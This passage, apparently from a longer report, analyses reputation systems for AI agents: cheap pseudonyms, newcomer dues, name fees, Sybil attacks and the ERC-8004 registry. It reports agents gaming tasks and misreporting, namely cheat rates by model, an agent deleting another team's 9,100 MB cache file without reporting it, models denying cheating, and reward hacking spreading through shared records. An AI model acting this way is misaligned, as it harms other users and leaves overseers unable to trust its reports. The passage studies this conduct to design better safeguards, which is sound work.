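Theorists of reputation usually assume that a player keeps one name for the whole game and that the record under that name is mostly correct. In the experiments with language models, the researchers' software kept each agent's name fixed. Neither condition is guaranteed on open platforms, because anyone who can start one agent can usually start another under a new name, and much of the information about what agents have done comes from the agents themselves.

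### Starting again under a new name

According to Zerhoudi and colleagues, an agent could register on Moltbook with a single request that needed no login. A human then confirmed the account by email and with a post on X. Someone with several email and X accounts could repeat this process, so an agent with a bad record could start again under a new account.

In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) worked out how much cooperation survives when new names are free. Their players meet at random in a prisoner's dilemma. Two cooperators get 1 each, and two defectors get nothing. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 2, while the cooperator loses 1. After each round, newcomers replace a share α of the players. Everyone can see the full history of every name, but nobody can tell a newcomer from an old player with a new name.

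If names are permanent, players can cooperate with everyone except those who broke the rules in the previous round, and almost nobody defects on purpose. This stops working if new names are free, because a player can defect, gain 1 and return under a new name to be treated like any other newcomer.

The players can protect themselves by treating newcomers badly. Newcomers "pay their dues" by cooperating with established players, who defect against them with probability q. A newcomer who meets such a defection gets −1 instead of 1, and the established player gets 2 instead of 1. If the population is large and mistakes are rare, an established player can expect to do better in each round than a newcomer by

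2q(1 − α) + qα = q(2 − α)

A player who defects gains 1 now but loses this advantage in the next round, unless they leave the game first. Defecting therefore doesn't pay if

q ≥ 1 / ((1 − α)(2 − α))

Even if established players defect no more often than this, the group loses α / (2 − α) of what full cooperation would give it.

| Players replaced each round | How often established players defect against newcomers | Share of the gains lost |
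|---|---|---|
| 2% | 52% | 1.0% |
| 10% | 58% | 5.3% |
| 20% | 69% | 11.1% |

With 10% turnover, newcomers' payoffs average about −0.05 in their first round, while established players' average about 1.06. Honest newcomers do worse because there might be free riders among them. Distrusting newcomers only after a round in which somebody misbehaved would help little in a large group, where somebody makes a mistake in almost every round. Friedman and Resnick prove that when players occasionally make mistakes, no equilibrium does much better than dues.

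Turnover could be far higher among agents than among people, since an operator may start an agent for one task and shut it down an hour later. Above about 38% turnover, the formula requires a probability greater than 1, so even defecting against every newcomer for a round wouldn't be enough. Dues can therefore work only if agents' names last beyond a single session.

### Contributions as dues

Newcomers could instead earn help by first contributing to the collective good. On a knowledge store, for example, agents could refuse to help a name until it has posted a fix that others have confirmed. Panchanathan and Boyd's Shunners treat non-contributors this way. Under this rule, a free rider gains nothing by taking a new name, because the new name has no contributions either.

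The rule also deters contributors from refusing to help others and then changing their names. With the numbers used earlier, an agent saves 1 by refusing but loses 6 by making another contribution to establish a new name.

These dues waste less than those in Friedman and Resnick's model, where each defection against a newcomer takes 2 from the newcomer and gives only 1 to the established player. In the five-player public goods game, a contributor loses 6 but the other four players gain 16 in total. Limits on what new accounts can do, such as those Moltbook introduced, hold newcomers back without giving anyone else a comparable benefit.

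However, an agent may need help before it has anything to offer. The rule also gives agents a reason to post the same fix under several names, so somebody has to check that each contribution is new as well as useful.

### Charging for names or rationing them

A platform could charge for each name, but no single fee may work if some members are much richer than others. In an example from Friedman and Resnick, 10% of players leave each round, and a payment matters a hundred times less to wealthy players than to poor ones. A fee would have to be about 111 to stop a wealthy player from defecting and buying a new name. A poor player can expect to gain only 10 over a lifetime in the game, so would never pay it. Similarly, a fee too small for a large company to notice might keep out a student's agent.

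Their preferred solution is for an intermediary to certify at most one name per person in each community, and for members to refuse to cooperate with uncertified names. A blind signature lets the intermediary certify a name without seeing it. The intermediary knows who has a certified name but not which name it is, so members can stay anonymous even though they cannot escape a bad record by switching names.

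Ford and Strauss (2008) likewise blame disposable identities, not anonymity, for most failures of accountability online. They propose "pseudonym parties", where people turn up in person and each receives one online identity. Attending takes time, but it is hard to attend as two people at once.

Rationing names among agents in the same way would achieve little, because one operator can start a thousand agents. The limit has to apply to the people or organisations that run the agents, and somebody has to check who they are.

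People may also keep a name for reasons that don't apply to agents. Brennan and Pettit (2004), in *Esteem, Identifiability and the Internet*, argue that the desire for esteem still influences people who use pseudonyms, although they can escape some disapproval by changing names. When an agent without that desire changes names, it loses only the future help that its old name would have brought.

### Whose reputation is it?

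A reputation could belong to a running copy of an agent, to the model behind it or to its operator. These are usually the same for a human contributor, who can't make copies of themselves or replace their brain with a newer version.

A running copy of an agent is a poor choice for what a reputation record should track. An operator could copy a well-regarded agent ten times and let all ten benefit from a record that only one of them earned. The operator could also erase an agent's memory but keep its name, so that it is held responsible for conduct it can't remember. And if a copy stops existing when its session ends, the threat of being refused help next week can't influence it.

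Others can learn more about what an agent is likely to do from its model. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public tracker that includes tests of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The table shows some of its results for 20 models, including several that Faisal (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*.

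| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The estimates are imprecise (the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%), but the largest differences between models are far too big for imprecision to explain. If an operator switched an agent from Gemini 4 Neon to Gemini 3.8 Flash, the agent's good record could immediately become misleading, even though its name and instructions hadn't changed.

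If a reputation belonged to the model, operators would have little reason to contribute. Suppose a thousand operators use the same model and one of them pays for a useful contribution. All thousand benefit from the model's improved reputation, so the reputation is itself a collective good, and the other operators can free ride on it. The model's developer would have a stronger incentive, but it doesn't decide whether a particular agent contributes.

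The operator is a better choice, because it outlasts any session and pays for the agent's work. It may also care about a score that means nothing to the agent, since its bill is smaller if a good score brings help that saves computing time. The operator can also replace a model that keeps damaging its standing.

If an operator's agents shared standing and one fix entitled all of them to help, an operator with a hundred agents could receive a lot of help while contributing very little. The record would have to compare what the agents contribute with what they use. It should probably also note which model did the work, so that others can tell when the old evidence no longer applies.

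### Sacrifice when someone else pays

In Willer's account, contributors earn status by giving up something of their own. An agent that uses 50,000 tokens to test a stranger's fix spends its operator's money, and nothing suggests that the agent itself gives anything up. It may have used that many tokens because it was following an instruction or because it is inefficient.

Observers also cannot do what people did in Willer's Study 3 and judge what share of its resources an agent has given, because most agents have no savings of their own. Their operators have budgets, so heavy spending might show that an operator cares about the shared resource, but outsiders rarely know how large the budget is or whether anybody is watching it.

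Rewarding agents for the resources they use would also encourage waste. If two agents produce the same fix and one uses ten times as many tokens, that agent hasn't given the group any more. A reputation record for agents would work better if it measured what the group received.

### Scoring the work itself

Liang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Contributes! Incentivizing Strategic Cooperation in Multi-LLM Systems*, take this approach with teams of three small language models. The models work on a task one after another, each seeing some or all of the earlier outputs. During training, each agent's reward is

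reward = −token cost + (ρ / n) × C − penalty + γ × (c / B) × C

Here c is the score of the agent's own output, C is the score of the team's final answer and n is the number of agents. The penalty applies only if C falls below a required score B. The designer chooses the weights ρ and γ.

Without the last term, this is a public goods game in which each agent shares in the team's success but loses reward for its own effort. The last term raises an agent's reward when its own output is better, so it is a selective incentive. Using more tokens lowers the reward, which is nearly the opposite of respecting someone for how much they sacrifice.

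The reward appears to help. When each agent saw only the previous agent's output, teams trained with the reward solved 93% of a set of school maths problems, compared with 79% for the same models without it. When agents could see all the earlier outputs, the figures were 96% and 77%. The gains on a test of general knowledge were smaller, at six points in the first setup and one point in the second.

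Scoring agents separately matters because the team's result depends heavily on which agent goes last. One team solved 66% of the maths problems when the smallest model went last, and 95% when the order was reversed. A record based only on team results would have blamed or credited the same agents for their position in the order.

But none of these scores comes from the other agents. An evaluator scores each output, using accuracy for multiple-choice questions and a separately trained model for summaries. The designer then converts the scores into rewards. A knowledge store often has no answer key to score entries against. The framework also assumes that every agent produces something when prompted. That is reasonable for a team under one designer, but it leaves out the simplest free rider on an open platform, an agent that reads others' entries but never posts.

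### What a score can still certify

A score can show that an agent's fixes passed independent tests or that its earlier warnings proved correct, but not that the agent cares about the group. Passed tests and correct warnings are good reasons to use the agent's work and perhaps to help it in return.

The tests have to measure the right thing. Faisal describes a Gray Swan scenario in which an agent had to free up space in a build cache, a store of files shared by several software teams. The agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. A record that counted only freed space would have listed this as a contribution.

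Asking agents what they did is unlikely to be enough for an accurate reputation record. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, and most would not admit to cheating when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

Publishing agents' work can spread cheating. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents and six leading models. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' submissions. When the record was empty and the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated. Among agents that saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated.

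Marking the cheat as rejected had surprisingly little effect. Most agents still copied it, although only 34% cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected it. Cheating also carried over to a different problem with an empty record. There, 70% of agents cheated again if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% of those that had earlier seen an empty record.

More information about past conduct doesn't always make reputation work better. Other agents need to know that an agent has cheated, but they are safer not seeing how. A platform could publish the verdict and hide the method if it checked the work before other agents read it. Somebody would then need the power to withhold or remove entries, and the other agents would have to trust verdicts they couldn't inspect.

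### False praise, false blame and silence

Suppose ten clients have given an agent an average rating of 40 out of 100. If its owner creates 30 accounts and gives the agent 100 from each, the average rises to 85. The owner could also use those accounts to give a rival agent zeros, so that other agents stop helping the rival. Security researchers call this use of many false identities a Sybil attack.

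A platform can accept ratings only from clients who prove they paid the agent. This keeps out strangers, but an owner can still hire their own agent and rate it. Since the payment goes back to the owner, each false rating costs little more than the transaction fee.

Another defence is to give more weight to reviewers with a long record. The owner of false accounts then has to maintain them for longer, but new reviewers' honest reports also count for less, which puts newcomers at another disadvantage. Agents can also compare reports with their own experience, as they did with the colluders in ALIGN, though this doesn't help when they deal with someone for the first time.

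Reviewers may also have reasons to withhold negative feedback. Friedman and Resnick note that eBay's founder had to urge users to post it, apparently because they feared receiving it in return. After a mix-up, one buyer received a cheque for more than the item's price and a request not to leave a negative comment. An AI agent may not feel awkward about complaining, but if it cares about its payoff, it has just as much reason to avoid retaliation or take the money.

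Repeating the work avoids much of this, because a test result doesn't depend on whether the reviewer liked the agent, though somebody still has to pay for the second run.

### Public registries for agents

ERC-8004 is a standard meant to give agents a shared record on the Ethereum blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together. People from MetaMask, the Ethereum Foundation, Google and Coinbase proposed it in August 2025, according to Singh (2026).

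The draft of Ethereum's *ERC-8004* describes three registries. The first identifies each agent with a token, and whoever holds the token owns the agent. The second stores clients' ratings from 0 to 100. The third stores the verdicts of validators, which might repeat an agent's work or check a cryptographic proof that the agent did it properly.

Under the draft, an agent signs a permission for each client that may rate it. This blocks ratings from strangers but gives the agent some control over who reviews it. An owner could authorise friendly accounts and withhold permission from a client likely to complain. According to the draft, Sybil attacks remain possible, and other services are expected to work out which reviewers to trust. One such service, an explorer run by the blockchain company Quicknode (2026), gives less weight to ratings from accounts with little history.

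*ERC-8004* also leaves the language model out of an agent's signature. A developer objected to this in the public discussion of the standard, because changing the model can greatly alter how the agent behaves. The owner can change too, because the agent's token is transferable. Someone could buy a well-regarded agent and use its reputation to cheat clients.

But the possibility of a sale could also encourage good conduct. An operator that plans to close an agent normally has no reason to protect the agent's reputation in the last few rounds, unless it can sell the name. Friedman and Resnick cite a model by Tadelis in which the chance to sell a name privately has this effect. This only works if buyers pay more for good names and later clients still trust a name after it changes hands.

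More than 24,000 agents registered in the first week after ERC-8004 reached Ethereum's main network, according to *ERC-8004* by RNWY, which sells an alternative identity that owners can't transfer. The count shows early interest, but it doesn't measure how many of those agents did any work or how often anyone consulted their ratings. It also doesn't measure how many operators took part, because one owner can register many agents.

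The table compares ERC-8004 with two of the platforms described earlier and with the certified names that Friedman and Resnick proposed.

| System | Who keeps the record | Who holds the reputation | Who can exclude an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow for Agents | Stack Overflow | The user who registered the agent | Stack Overflow |
| Moltbook | Moltbook | The agent's account | Moltbook |
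| ERC-8004 | A public blockchain | Whoever owns the agent's token | No central party, but any client can refuse to deal with it |
| One certified name per person | The community's system | The person behind the name | Members, who refuse uncertified names and known defectors |

### Support without enforcement

Agents can refuse to help a free rider without anyone else's permission, and a reputation system needs no other penalty. They can also make newcomers pay dues, which reduces the need to know who is behind each name. A group with low turnover could manage its own membership this way, but if operators keep starting and stopping agents under new names, the group needs someone to connect those names to the operators.

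Agents can do much of the testing as well, particularly when running a fix takes few resources. But they need a shared rule for what counts as a contribution, a record that no member can secretly alter, and some way to deal with testers that lie. With ERC-8004, a group can have such a record without giving one company control of it. Services like Quicknode's explorer then choose which ratings to trust. If most agents relied on the same service, a low score from it could cut an agent off from help almost everywhere, even though the service itself imposed no penalty.

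In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde proposes that designers publish a "mechanism card" for each way of sustaining cooperation, listing the infrastructure it requires, its theoretical guarantees, its test results and any safety failures. A card for reputation would show that, like contracts, it needs outside support, because someone has to keep the names and records reliable. The agents can still decide for themselves whom to help.
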